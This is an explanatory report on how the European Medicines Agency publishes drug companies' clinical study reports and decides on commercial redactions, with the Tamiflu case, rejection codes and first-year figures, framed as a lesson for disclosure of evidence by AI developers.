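# Commercial Redactions in Published Drug Submissions, and Their Lessons for Evidence from AI Developers

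## How confidential drug trial evidence came to be published

A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine in the European Union. Most innovative medicines go through a single EU-wide procedure. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose expert committee assesses the evidence and gives an opinion, and the European Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the company, which designs the trials, pays for them and analyses the results.

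For decades, regulators in Europe and the United States treated the trial reports that drug companies submitted as confidential. Doctors, patients and independent researchers could usually read only the journal articles that companies chose to publish and the regulator's summary of its assessment. Since 2010 the EU has reversed this policy in stages, and it now publishes millions of pages of trial reports a year, with some passages blacked out.

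The system is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable AI models also hold most of the evidence about the dangers of their own products. Regulators and outside evaluators may see parts of that evidence that the public does not, so somebody has to decide what to release. A medicines regulator has been making such decisions about drug evidence for more than a decade, under written rules and subject to court review.

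### What a company submits

The dossier is the file of evidence behind an application. It follows an international template and covers manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. The part on trials has three layers. The clinical overview presents the case for the medicine in a critical analysis, the clinical summary gives detailed facts from all the trials, and the clinical study reports cover one trial each. The study reports make up nearly all of the pages. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* lists 7,614 pages published that year for overviews, about 50,000 for summaries and 2.38 million for the section that holds the study reports.

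A clinical study report is the full account of one trial. It contains the protocol (the plan investigators had to follow), the statistical analysis plan, the results, and long tables and listings of what happened to participants, including the harms they suffered. In 2009, staff of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, inspected 15 such reports. The reports on one anti-obesity drug were 1,500 to 2,000 pages long each, and the reports on another were 4,000 to 26,000 pages long.

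A journal article condenses a trial into a few pages and leaves much out. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a comparison based on 16 drug assessments by IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates treatments. The researchers checked whether each kind of document gave complete information on 12 items that readers need to judge a trial, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments and which adverse events occurred. Study reports gave complete information for 90% of items, trial registry entries for 51% and journal publications for 46%. The researchers had study reports for 101 trials and publications for 192, so the figures do not cover exactly the same trials, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

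### The Tamiflu reports

The best-known example of this gap's consequences is Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it, and health authorities in several countries expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these expectations to one 2003 article, which pooled ten trials that the manufacturer had run in the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration knew of the same trials but had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and it required the label to say so.

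Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team working for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who pool the results of medical trials. In December 2009, after the team had published doubts in the medical journal *BMJ* about the drug's effect on complications, Roche publicly promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It had also offered the reviewers a contract, which they declined to sign because it would have made all the data confidential and barred them from disclosing that the contract existed. Roche eventually supplied about 3,200 pages, covering parts of the ten reports.

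Roche kept changing its reasons for withholding the rest. It said at various times that another group was already doing a similar analysis, that the reviewers lacked independence, and that patient confidentiality, intellectual property and data exclusivity (the period in which competitors may not rely on a company's trial data) prevented disclosure. In April 2011 it wrote that the reviewers had "all the detail you need to undertake a review", and they replied that this was for them to judge.

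Doshi and colleagues got further with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which answered their access request in 2011 with tens of thousands of pages. These documented serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had reported none, and gave details of how the trials had classified outcomes such as pneumonia. EMA had redacted the reports only lightly, and Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in them, though Roche's competitors might have judged differently. EMA did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never expressly asked for them, so no access rule could have made it release them.

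The reviewers obtained the complete reports after what they called a "4-year campaign", conducted with editors at the *BMJ*, according to MDedge's *Convincing evidence of benefit lacking despite stockpiling*. The resulting review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on 46 trials of Tamiflu and similar drugs and more than 160,000 pages of study reports.

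The argument about the drug continued after outsiders gained access to the trial evidence. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports general agreement that it shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy adults and adolescents, but continuing disagreement between the Cochrane group and Roche-sponsored researchers about how it does so. Another pooled analysis found that it does reduce chest complications and hospital admissions in adults with influenza. But the two sides could now argue over the trials themselves, whereas before 2011 outsiders had mostly argued over the manufacturer's summary of them.

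### Three routes to publication

Trial evidence now reaches the public in the EU by three routes, and a single study report can come out through more than one of them.

| Route | What starts it | What it covers | Where the documents go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on request (Regulation 1049/2001 and Policy 0043) | Someone asks EMA for a document | Any document EMA holds, apart from passages under a legal exception | To the person who asked |
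| Publication on EMA's own initiative (Policy 0070) | EMA finishes assessing an application, or the company withdraws it | Clinical overview, clinical summary and study reports, wherever the trials took place | EMA's clinical data website |
| Public trial database (Clinical Trials Regulation) | A sponsor applies to run a trial in the EU | Protocol, official assessments, summary of results and, after a marketing authorisation, the study report | The Clinical Trials Information System |

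**Release on request** is based on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by EU institutions. Another law extends it to EMA. The most relevant exception requires an institution to refuse access where disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in release. EMA handles requests under its Policy 0043. Of the 732 requests it received in 2025, 45% came from the pharmaceutical industry and 18% from universities and research institutes. Release can be slow. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* concerned a researcher's complaint that EMA was sending redacted study reports in batches and taking too long. The Ombudsman found the pace reasonable, given that the requests covered several tens of thousands of pages.

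Under Policy 0070, EMA publishes the clinical part of the dossier without waiting for a request, whether the application succeeded, failed or was withdrawn. The package includes three appendices to each study report, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*: the protocol, a blank sample of the form on which investigators record each patient's data, and the documentation of the statistical methods. Anyone with an EMA account can read or download the package, on terms that limit use to academic and other non-commercial research. The company proposes redactions and EMA reviews them. A black box with a red label marks commercially confidential information, which is non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. A light blue box marks personal data.

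The policy does not cover raw data on individual patients, trials that nobody submitted to EMA, or medicines that companies submitted to national regulators instead. EMA planned a second phase for the patient data, but it had not begun when *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) reviewed the rules. Some national regulators have been much less open than EMA. The paper cites research from 2018 and 2019 in which the German, Finnish and Polish authorities refused access to study reports on grounds of confidentiality.

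**The Clinical Trials Regulation**, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, applies much earlier in a medicine's life. Since 31 January 2022 it has governed trials in the EU, including trials of products that never reach the market, and it requires a public database of them. EMA maintains the database, while national authorities decide whether each trial may go ahead. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* reports more than 13,000 first applications since the launch and more than 10,600 authorised trials.

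The routes also differ in legal force. EMA cannot set aside Regulation 1049/2001 or the Clinical Trials Regulation, because they are legislation, but it can suspend Policy 0070, which is a decision of its own management board, and has already done so once.

### From a refusal in 2007 to the current rules

The change from confidentiality to publication as the default began on 29 June 2007, when two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen made a request to EMA. They asked for the study reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two anti-obesity drugs, rimonabant and orlistat, so that they could compare the protocols and unpublished results with the published papers. EMA refused in August and again in September, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests, and on 8 October the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman. *Opening up data at the European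 Medicines Agency* (Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, 2011) is their own account of the dispute.

Over the next three years EMA gave several arguments against releasing the reports. It said that competitors could use them to develop similar drugs or work out a company's long-term strategy, and that judging the safety and efficacy of medicines was EMA's job. It also said that removing personal data would be too much work, since the documents on one drug alone filled about 500 volumes, and that what remained would be worthless to the researchers.

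The European Ombudsman's inspection in October 2009 undermined much of this. By then the researchers had specified that they wanted only the main placebo-controlled trials, which filled 33 volumes for orlistat. The Ombudsman found no patient names in the files and nothing about the composition or manufacture of either drug. Meanwhile, the Danish Medicines Agency had given the same researchers 56 study reports on a third anti-obesity drug, about a year after they asked.

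In May 2010 the Ombudsman, P. Nikiforos Diamandouros, called EMA's refusal maladministration and recommended that it release the documents or give a convincing explanation for withholding them. On 31 August EMA agreed to release the documents and to apply the same principles to later requests. The researchers received their data on 1 February 2011. By then, rimonabant had been off the EU market for more than two years, following a safety and efficacy review by an EMA committee.

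On 30 November 2010 EMA announced the wider access policy now known as Policy 0043. Diamandouros said in the press release *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010) that it gave "wider effect" to his recommendations in this case and in another about side effects of an acne drug. The complaint was probably not the only reason for the policy, since EMA had told the Ombudsman in January 2008 that it meant to consult on its approach to transparency.

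Within two years, senior regulators were arguing for openness. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), from EMA and three national agencies, wrote that clinical trial data should not count as commercially confidential. They worried instead that someone might identify a patient from the data, or that careless re-analysis might set off a health scare. They also doubted that independent researchers were as disinterested as they seemed, since academics have careers to advance, and wrote that "ego trumps money" more often than not.

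EMA's management board adopted Policy 0070 on 2 October 2014 to cover applications submitted from the start of 2015. The first two dossiers went online on 20 October 2016. A year later, EMA had published documents from 54 regulatory procedures, totalling more than 1.3 million pages, according to its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018).

EMA stopped publication in December 2018, when it was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed publication in 2020 for COVID-19 medicines only (Fernández López 2024, *Legacy procedures*), and in September 2023 for medicines with a new active substance.

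The current scope took effect with committee opinions given in May 2025. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) lists all new applications for a first authorisation, line extensions (such as a new strength or form of an existing medicine) and major applications to add a new use. The scope also includes data on medicines for new health emergencies. It excludes generics (copies of an existing medicine), biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) and hybrids (which rely partly on an existing medicine's data and partly on new trials). Applications for these excluded products usually contain little clinical data, and LexBlog reports that EMA had noticed few people looked at it. Still, such products accounted for 15 of the 54 procedures published in the first year. Anyone who wants trial reports for them now has to ask under Regulation 1049/2001, and EMA counted 421 requests in that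 queue in its 2025 figures.

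## What counts as commercially confidential

Information counts as commercially confidential if it is not already public and its release may harm the company economically. EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), the revised Policy 0070, protects only a "legitimate economic interest". Under the policy, clinical data in general are not considered confidential, and only limited parts of a report can be.

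Joint guidance from EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network of national regulators, applies the same idea to the whole dossier, including the manufacturing and animal-study sections that Policy 0070 leaves out (HMA/EMA, 2024). The guidance, which replaced a 2012 version, covers EU-wide and national authorisations once the regulator has decided or the company has withdrawn its application. It matters most when documents are released on request, because a request can cover any part of the dossier.

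### Not public, and harmful to release

Companies are supposed to check what is already public before they propose a redaction. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018), the manual for Policy 0070, lists the minimum places to look: the company's own website, EMA's website, trial registries, regulators in other countries, textbooks and journals. EMA also rejects redactions of anything that readers could infer from public sources, or that only describes how the company followed a textbook or an official guideline. In practice, the company has to point to something new in the passage. As an exception, HMA/EMA allow regulators to keep treating information as confidential if it became public through a breach of the law.

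However, information does not count as commercially confidential just because it is unpublished. EMA's list of inadequate justifications includes that the results have not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The company also has to explain how access could "specifically and actually" undermine its interests, in the words of HMA/EMA. Under Policy 0070, EMA considers the nature of the product, the competition in its market, whether other countries have approved it, how novel the development programme was, and what else the company is developing. The same detail could therefore be confidential for a new type of drug with close rivals but not for an old one.

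### Two versions of the definition

The 2024 guidance drops the word "legitimate" and protects the "economic interest or competitive position" of whoever owns the information. The mention of competitive position changes little, because EMA already used "economic or competitive position" in the body of Policy 0070 and uses similar words in its standard refusals.

Dropping "legitimate" looks more serious. Read literally, the definition without that word covers an unpublished side effect, since nobody outside the company knows about it and publishing it would hurt sales. A company has an economic interest in hiding bad results, but hardly a legitimate one. Regulators do not need the word to get such results published, though, because HMA/EMA state separately that clinical information is not confidential in itself, and EMA's manual for Policy 0070 lists adverse reactions among the things EMA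 will not hide.

The drug company Gilead asked what "undermine" and "economic interest or competitive position" meant. In its published replies to the consultation, EMA (2025) declined to define them, because the guidance has to work in different legal settings. What counts as confidential therefore depends more on the lists of examples than on the definition.

The change in whose information is protected has a clearer practical effect. Policy 0070 protects the applicant and anyone with intellectual property in the clinical reports. The 2024 wording also covers a supplier or contract manufacturer whose process details appear in another company's dossier. EUCOPE, a trade association of smaller drug companies, wanted the text to mention only the holder of the authorisation, but EMA refused because other parties may own the information.

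### General description and exact detail

Under the working rule that HMA/EMA apply to manufacturing, general information should be disclosed but detailed information may be confidential. For a protein medicine, for example, regulators release the type of molecule, the number of amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) and the kind of cell that produces the protein, such as Chinese hamster ovary cells. They may withhold the exact amino acid sequence of a new active substance, the particular cell clone and the conditions in which the company grows it. They also disclose that the company has validated its process, meaning shown that it works reliably, but may withhold the details of the validation.

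The table sets out the main kinds of material, based on the HMA/EMA and EMA lists. The company must still justify everything in the last column.

| Material | Normally disclosed | May be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Principles of the process, storage conditions, shelf life | Process steps and settings, batch size, names of suppliers |
| Composition | Names of the ingredients, structure of the active substance | Exact quantities, impurities, details of crystal form and particle size |
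| Laboratory methods | Name and general description of the method, its validation parameters, the range it can measure | Reagents, equipment, specifications of the company's own tests |
| Trial design | Endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), entry criteria, protocol changes, statistical methods, justification of the sample size | Specific elements, in exceptional cases |
| Safety results | Adverse reactions, whether or not the product information mentions them | Patient exposure and sales by country |
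| Future plans | Uses that have been through a finished procedure | Planned studies, new formulations, new uses |
| Contracts | Names of contract research organisations and the fact that a contract exists | Terms of the contract |
| Scientific advice | Advice from any regulator about the approved use, with its timing | Advice about later developments |

Companies have long complained that they cannot tell general information from detailed information. EMEA (2007), as EMA was then abbreviated, replied that its experience of publishing assessment reports showed that "a clear distinction can be made". Seventeen years later Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generics, still found the distinction hard to make and asked for examples. EMA added a few and otherwise referred to the annex, which goes through the dossier section by section.

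EUCOPE observed that even the name of a test can reveal a manufacturing secret, since a chemist can work out from a test for traces of a particular catalyst how the company makes the substance. EMA kept the general rule that the type of test is not confidential, but said that a company could justify an exception.

HMA/EMA allow a company to withhold both which impurities a medicine contains and how much of each. Prescrire, a non-profit that provides independent continuing education for health professionals, objected, citing the nitrosamines, potent carcinogens that had turned up in some blood-pressure drugs and in the heartburn drug ranitidine. EMA replied that nobody could generalise from such cases, that it assesses each document on its merits, and that information on impurities may in general be confidential. An outside chemist looking for similar contaminants would therefore often have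 to work without the company's own impurity data, which makes safety problems harder to find.

EMA did not accept all of the companies' arguments about manufacturing. EUCOPE wanted stability studies, which measure how long a medicine lasts under set conditions, to count as confidential. EMA refused because companies often take the conditions for these studies from published official guidance.

### Trial design, safety and plans

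Design details and safety results are open for a different reason from general manufacturing information. EMA holds that readers need them to understand how the company ran its trials, whether the findings are reliable, how safe and effective the product is, and why the regulator decided as it did. Showing that a rival would find the information useful does not entitle a company to withhold its statistical methods, the way it filled in missing data, its reasons for changing the protocol, or the purpose and outcome of audits during the trial.

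EMA releases an especially broad range of safety information, including adverse reactions that the approved product information does not mention and those from off-label use or from trials in diseases for which the company has not yet applied for approval. EMA does not let companies redact safety information just because people might read it out of context.

The patient exposure figures in the table are an important exception. HMA/EMA list exposure and sales volume by country among the information that may be confidential in a risk management plan, the document in which a company describes how it will monitor known and suspected harms. These figures show where the company sells its product, but an outsider would also need them to turn a count of reported harms in one country into a rate.

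The draft of the 2024 guidance singled out innovative study designs and analytical methods as cases where regulators would consider redaction. Prescrire objected that newer designs, such as trials without a comparison group, need more outside scrutiny because they leave more uncertainty about benefits and risks. EMA agreed, and the adopted text refers only to "exceptional and substantiated cases".

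Contracts between companies are generally confidential, but HMA/EMA release the names of contract research organisations, the firms that companies hire to run trials, because these firms may be responsible for important information in the dossier. The draft could be read as allowing the release of the contracts themselves, and the organisations' trade association, ACRO, asked for clarification. EMA confirmed that contract details may still be confidential.

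Regulators give a company scientific advice, on request, about how to develop its product. EUCOPE argued that regulators do not publish this advice, and asked them to remove it from the guidance's introductory list of other procedures to which the same principles may apply. EMA answered that it may disclose the documents once the related procedure is over. By then, the company has finished and submitted the work described in the advice about the approved use, but a competitor could still learn the company's plans from advice about a further use.

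### Annex 3 of Policy 0070

Annex 3 is a table of the places in clinical reports where confidential information is most likely to turn up, with a reason for each. It includes:

- planned studies and the reasons for the timing of the application
- advice from regulators outside the EU, and the company's reasons for departing from it
- specifications of the company's laboratory tests
- the three-dimensional arrangement of the molecule
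- trial objectives that played no part in the application
- the analysis behind the sample size

The fullest explanation concerns exploratory objectives, the extra questions a company adds to a trial to generate ideas. EMA gives the example of a new anti-inflammatory drug whose trials also measured patients' blood fats, to inform later studies rather than to support the application. A competitor who read this could guess at the next use the company had in mind. Publication can also prevent the company from patenting a biomarker (a measurable sign of disease or of response to treatment) studied under an exploratory objective, because the company may not yet have enough data to apply when the report comes out.

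Under the manual, companies should not assume that information listed in Annex 3 is confidential. EMA expects each passage to fall under Annex 3, to be absent from the manual's lists of non-confidential information, and to come with a specific reason from the company. The lists exclude much of what Annex 3 appears to protect. Annex 3 mentions exploratory endpoints, the reasoning behind the sample size, lot numbers and advice from non-EU regulators as possibly confidential. The lists include the first two, as well as the lot numbers of trial products and any regulator's advice about the approved use.

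EMA has not resolved this conflict. Its 2019 revision of the policy, made after the manual, changed only the governing law and the courts named in the terms of use, because of Brexit. Annex 3 is not a strict upper limit either, since EMA can accept a well-justified redaction that goes beyond it. The annex has also lost some of its role in the procedure, since the form on which companies justify their redactions no longer has a column for citing it, according to EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025).

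### How confidentiality lapses

EMA can reject a commercial redaction that it accepted before. Companies often submit the same study report again, for example when they apply to add a new use. EMA assesses the redactions afresh each time, even if it has already published the report, because confidentiality "can evolve over time".

The rules suggest several ways in which a redacted passage can stop being confidential. A regulator in another country may have published it, or the company may have described the study in a journal. A use that was only planned at the time of the first application may since have gone through its own regulatory procedure, which removes the protection for advice about that use. A company that redacted a biomarker so it could seek a patent may since have filed for one.

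The new assessment happens only if the report comes before EMA again. EMA's published answers to companies set no expiry date for old redactions, so a passage can stay redacted long after the reason for hiding it has gone. Anyone who wants to read the passage sooner can request the document under Regulation 1049/2001.

### The industry's case for a wider definition

Drug companies have argued for more than a decade that the definition protects too little. Their main argument is that publication cannot be undone. *Submission of comments on “External guidance on the procedural aspects”* (2015), from the European federation of research-based drug companies (EFPIA) and its vaccine makers' group, Vaccines Europe, argues that a company can clearly demonstrate the harm only "after the damage has occurred", when legal action no longer helps, and that EMA should therefore apply the precautionary principle.

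The point about timing is fair. EMA's terms of use forbid anyone to use published reports to support an application for a medicine anywhere in the world, and a company can enforce the terms itself under Dutch law. But EMA accepts no responsibility for whether users comply, and a rival who only reads a report for ideas would be very hard to catch.

The disagreement came up again over the 2024 guidance. The draft required the risk of harm to be "foreseeable and not purely hypothetical". EFPIA's response to the draft, *HMA/EMA guidance document on the identification of personal data* (2024), called this an "ambitious and potentially unrealistic standard" because it depends on what competitors may or may not do. Medicines for Europe added that every risk is hypothetical until it materialises. EMA refused to delete the sentence and pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice already applies this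 standard to requests for documents.

The sentence is nevertheless missing from the adopted guidance, which calls only for an explanation of how access could "specifically and actually" cause harm. This probably changes little for EMA, since the court's case law binds it anyway. National regulators work under their own access laws and may have slightly more discretion.

EFPIA also wanted whole categories of material to be confidential without any argument over individual passages:

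- **Manufacturing.** It asked regulators to exclude the entire manufacturing module, along with the summaries of manufacturing and animal studies, from release on request, because people who obtain documents that way face few controls on what they do with them. The adopted guidance keeps all of these sections within reach.
- **Unapproved uses.** It wanted all information about new uses, doses, combinations and biomarkers to be confidential "per se", since any of it might later become a trade secret or an invention. EMA replied that such details may be confidential when the company justifies them.
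- **Stopping a drug.** EFPIA asked for "reason for withdrawal and rebound" to go on the list of possible secrets in the clinical summary. The phrase resembles the heading under which companies report what happens to patients who stop taking a medicine. The adopted list does not include it.

Fixed categories would make the outcome easier to predict and save both sides work. But they would also hide material whose release would harm nobody and, in the last case, perhaps material that patients need. EMA likewise rejected a request from Medicines for Europe to replace "may be considered" confidential with "are considered".

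The industry had more success with narrower requests. EMA agreed that documents companies hand over for inspections can be confidential in individual cases, and it added several steps of the supply chain to the protected details. In 2015 EFPIA and Vaccines Europe had asked to redact interim results that could compromise an ongoing trial if published. The 2025 version of the manual has new instructions for temporarily redacting such results while a trial is still blinded, meaning participants or investigators do not know who is receiving which treatment. These redactions protect the trial and do not depend on commercial harm.

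An overriding public interest can justify releasing even confidential information on request, but it is still unclear to both companies and requesters what qualifies. EFPIA called the concept vague and "entirely at the discretion" of the regulators, and EMA declined to define it. The vagueness does little to help requesters, because HMA/EMA do not accept general appeals to transparency as proof of an overriding interest.

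## How a company's redaction request is decided

Under Policy 0070, the company marks the passages it wants to hide, and EMA accepts each redaction only if the company convinces it that publishing the passage would cause harm. The review takes up to 84 days, and EMA has to publish the documents within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the medicine.

### From invitation to publication

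EMA starts the procedure on day 121 of a standard assessment, about 90 days of assessment time before the committee gives its opinion on whether to recommend the medicine. It sends the company an invitation and a preliminary list of the documents it expects to publish. Under EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), the company has 14 calendar days to agree to the list or object. To object, it must name the documents or pages it thinks fall outside the policy and explain why. EMA updates the list if the company submits more clinical documents later in the assessment, and uses the list to check that the package is complete.

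The company can also ask for early advice on its redactions. It sends EMA sample documents with the proposed redactions marked and explained, and EMA indicates how it is likely to decide. This saves work when the same detail appears in many documents. EMA still formally reviews every request once the full package arrives.

EMA offered similar help during the policy's first year, and 33 companies accepted while six declined. According to EMA, those that accepted were twice as likely to pass the first check of their package, although they may also have been more careful in general.

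For a new medicine, the company can submit its redaction proposal from day 181 of the assessment until 30 days after the opinion. The package contains:

- all the reports on the agreed list, with the proposed redactions marked but still legible
- a justification table for each document in which the company wants commercial redactions
- a report on how the company anonymised personal data
- a declaration that the reports are otherwise the same as those the committee assessed

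The review then follows a fixed calendar, which EMA set out in the 2018 version of its manual:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company submits the redaction proposal |
| 10 | EMA tells the company whether the package is valid |
| 47 | EMA sends its conclusion on the commercial redactions and its comments on the anonymisation |
| 54 | The company agrees in writing to the conclusion on commercial redactions |
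| 61 | The company answers EMA's comments on the anonymisation, if there were any |
| 74 | The company submits the final package |
| 84 | EMA publishes it |

EMA revised the manual in May 2025, but the main time limits still apply. Certara (2025), a firm that prepares such packages for drug companies, gives the same 84-day maximum and the same seven days for the company to agree to EMA's conclusion. It says EMA has granted extensions on request. If a company submits its proposal on the last day allowed and the review takes the full 84 days, EMA publishes 114 days after the opinion, six days before its deadline.

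On day 10, EMA checks the package's form, looking for marked passages missing from the justification table, empty columns, and tables that repeat the same unspecific reason throughout. If any document is missing, the company has to resubmit the whole package within seven days. In the first year, 14 of the 54 packages failed this check, five of them from one company. The most common mistake was not following EMA's rules for naming files.

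EMA then assesses the company's reasons. If one is unclear, EMA marks it in the table and gives the company five to seven days to improve it. There is only one such round, and EMA rejects the request if the company does not reply. Finally, EMA accepts, partly accepts or rejects each request.

In the final package, the company replaces the accepted passages with black boxes and restores the rest. In the first year, companies had to correct 19 of the 54 final packages. Most often they had applied the personal-data redactions wrongly or not at all, and some had not carried out EMA's decisions on commercial redactions. In one published package the company had not locked a redaction, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public told EMA the next day, and EMA took the documents down within hours. The 2025 version of the manual has a new section on checking the final package.

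EMA and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, have a pilot scheme in which one agency reviews the package and both publish it. They may use it when they are assessing the same medicine in parallel and most of the documents overlap. Some redactions on EMA's website may therefore be Health Canada's decisions.

### The justification table and the rejection codes

The justification table lists the passages the company wants to redact and its reason for each. EMA enters its decisions in the same table. Each file needs its own table, so a study report with its three appendices in separate files needs four tables.

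Besides showing novelty and specific harm, the company has to name the ongoing development programme that the information relates to. The redaction should cover as little text as possible. If a volume per kilogram is secret, for example, the company may hide the number but not the unit.

EMA gives eleven examples of inadequate justifications. In one, the company argues that disclosure "may enable third party access to business-critical information". Another, about contacts with regulators, mentions "approaches and interactions which could give competitors substantial advantages". Neither explains what a competitor could do with the information. A third cites the time and money the company spent developing its laboratory methods, but this doesn't show that anyone could copy the methods from the passage it wants redacted.

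EMA explains each rejection with one or more of five standard codes:

- **Code 01, already public.** EMA adds a reference to the place where the information appears.
- **Code 02, common knowledge.** The passage only reflects widely known practice or official guidelines. EMA again cites a public source.
- **Code 03, public interest.** Readers need the passage to understand the trials, the medicine or the committee's opinion.
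- **Code 04, insufficient justification.** The company's reason is too vague to show how publication would harm it.
- **Code 05, irrelevant justification.** The reason does not fit the passage, for example because the company wrote it for a different one.

EMA's summary of the 2025 revision mentions no change to these codes.

To reject a redaction under code 04 or 05, EMA only has to find that the company has not shown that publishing the passage would cause harm. A company can therefore lose protection for a real secret because it explained the harm badly. Placing this burden on the company can be justified because it knows far more than EMA about its competitors and plans, and EMA would otherwise have to guess at harms that nobody had described.

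Code 03 is the only rejection code whose standard wording does not mention harm to the company, so proof of harm is unlikely to prevent a rejection under it.

### Four requests in one report

An invented example shows how the codes work. A company has developed a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis and hopes to sell it later for psoriasis. It asks EMA to accept four redactions in the report on its main trial.

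The company first asks to redact the explanation of the trial's size. It had expected 50% of patients on the drug and 35% on placebo to improve. It calculated that it needed 223 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting this difference, and recruited 240 per group to allow for dropouts. It argues that rivals could use these assumptions to plan their own trials. EMA rejects the request under code 03, because the justification of the sample size is on EMA's list of non-confidential information.

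The next request covers the proportion of patients whose morning stiffness improved after 24 weeks. The company has overlooked that it posted this figure on the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov a year ago. EMA rejects the request under code 01 and cites the registry entry. A better justification would not have changed the decision, because the figure was already public.

The company also wants to remove a paragraph about advice from the US Food and Drug Administration on a future psoriasis trial, arguing that publication would damage its competitive position. EMA asks for details, the company rewords the claim, and EMA rejects the request under code 04.

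This request could have succeeded, since regulators may withhold advice about later uses of a medicine. The company should have explained that it had not announced the psoriasis trial, and named a competitor with a similar drug that could bring its own trial forward. If it had pasted in a justification about its laboratory methods, EMA would have used code 05.

Finally, the company asks to redact two reagents, their concentrations, and the temperature and duration of one step in the test that measures the drug in patients' blood. It explains that the drug sticks to blood proteins, which makes standard tests unreliable, and that it solved the problem with these conditions, which it has never published. It is using the same test in its psoriasis programme, and a competitor with a similar molecule could copy the conditions and save months of work.

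EMA accepts this request, but the general description of the method stays visible. If the company had marked the whole section, EMA would probably have accepted only part of the redaction.

### When the company disagrees

If a company does not accept EMA's conclusion, EMA adopts a formal decision, which the company can ask the General Court of the European Union to annul. The company can also apply for interim relief, a court order that suspends the decision until the court rules on the case.

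If the company applies for interim relief, EMA publishes the company's version of the documents, with the disputed passages blacked out. After the court's final decision on interim relief, the company submits a new version that follows the ruling, and EMA publishes it in place of the old one. This procedure protects the company from an irreversible disclosure without delaying the publication of thousands of pages over a few disputed lines. But the company can keep a passage hidden for as long as the interim proceedings last, even if EMA was right to reject the redaction.

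Readers may not notice a dispute, because the company lists the contested redactions by page and line in its cover letter, which EMA does not publish.

EMA does not publish its conclusions on undisputed redactions either, and asks companies to leave the completed justification tables out of the final package. A reader sees a labelled black box over the text but cannot find out what kind of information it covers, what harm the company predicted, or which other requests EMA refused. EMA does publish the company's report on how it anonymised personal data.

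Keeping the tables confidential makes sense, because a convincing explanation of why a passage is sensitive will often reveal what is in it. But EMA could publish the category of each accepted redaction, such as laboratory methods or future plans, without revealing much. Readers have no say during the review and can challenge a redaction only by requesting the document.

Under the 2018 manual, EMA will publish a notice of non-compliance if a company fails to submit a complete package. In the first year, every company supplied its documents, including those that had withdrawn their applications.

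### Temporary redactions for blinded trials

Companies sometimes apply for authorisation using interim results, while the trial is still blinded. Publishing these results could show which treatment is doing better. Participants might then leave the trial or ask for the other treatment, and investigators might judge their patients' symptoms differently.

Under the 2018 manual, EMA did not publish a study while its main part was still running. It waited until the last participant's last visit, and the company promised in a published statement to submit the study then. If only a follow-up period was still running, EMA published the report on the main part.

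The May 2025 version allows temporary redactions instead, and interim reports are now in principle subject to publication. Certara describes the process. The company first agrees its approach with EMA. It then submits an interim package in which the sensitive results are labelled "BLD", for blinding, and records in its anonymisation report which data it has hidden. If heavy redaction would make a document much less useful, the company can defer the whole document. After the trial is unblinded, the company submits a final package that removes these redactions and includes any deferred documents.

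EMA had already used the label for COVID-19 medicines, for which it published interim data between 2020 and 2023, according to *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by the EMA official who runs clinical data publication.

Commercial redactions have no expiry date, but blinding redactions are supposed to end when the trial no longer needs to be blinded. Readers may still have to wait years for the results, because some trials stay blinded that long and the company has to prepare a second package before the results appear.

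### The first year's figures

The most detailed figures on commercial redactions cover the first year of publication. EMA counted 454 requests in 145 documents, counting each passage once per document even if it appeared several times. It accepted 109 requests (24%) and rejected 345 (76%). EMA could reject a request for more than one reason, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 345.

| Reason for rejection | Requests |
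|---|---|
| 01, already public | 172 |
| 02, common knowledge | 61 |
| 03, public interest | 57 |
| 04, insufficient justification | 216 |
| 05, irrelevant justification | 50 |

EMA found the justification insufficient in 63% of the rejected requests, and the information was already public in half of them. It cited the public interest in only one in six. Most of the disputes were therefore about whether the company had prepared its request properly, and few required EMA to weigh the company's interests against the public's. The report does not show how the reasons overlapped, so it is unclear how many requests might have succeeded with a better explanation.

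EMA divides the 109 accepted requests into 49 about the make-up and manufacture of the product and 60 about clinical matters. Of the 49, 39 concerned the product's composition, mostly the exact amounts of inactive ingredients. Another six concerned the manufacturing process, and four the criteria for comparing how different versions of the product dissolve. The 60 clinical redactions covered:

- details of laboratory methods (24)
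- future development plans (18)
- contracts with suppliers and vendors (11)
- payments to trial volunteers (5)
- numbers of patients exposed to the medicine in each country after its launch (2)

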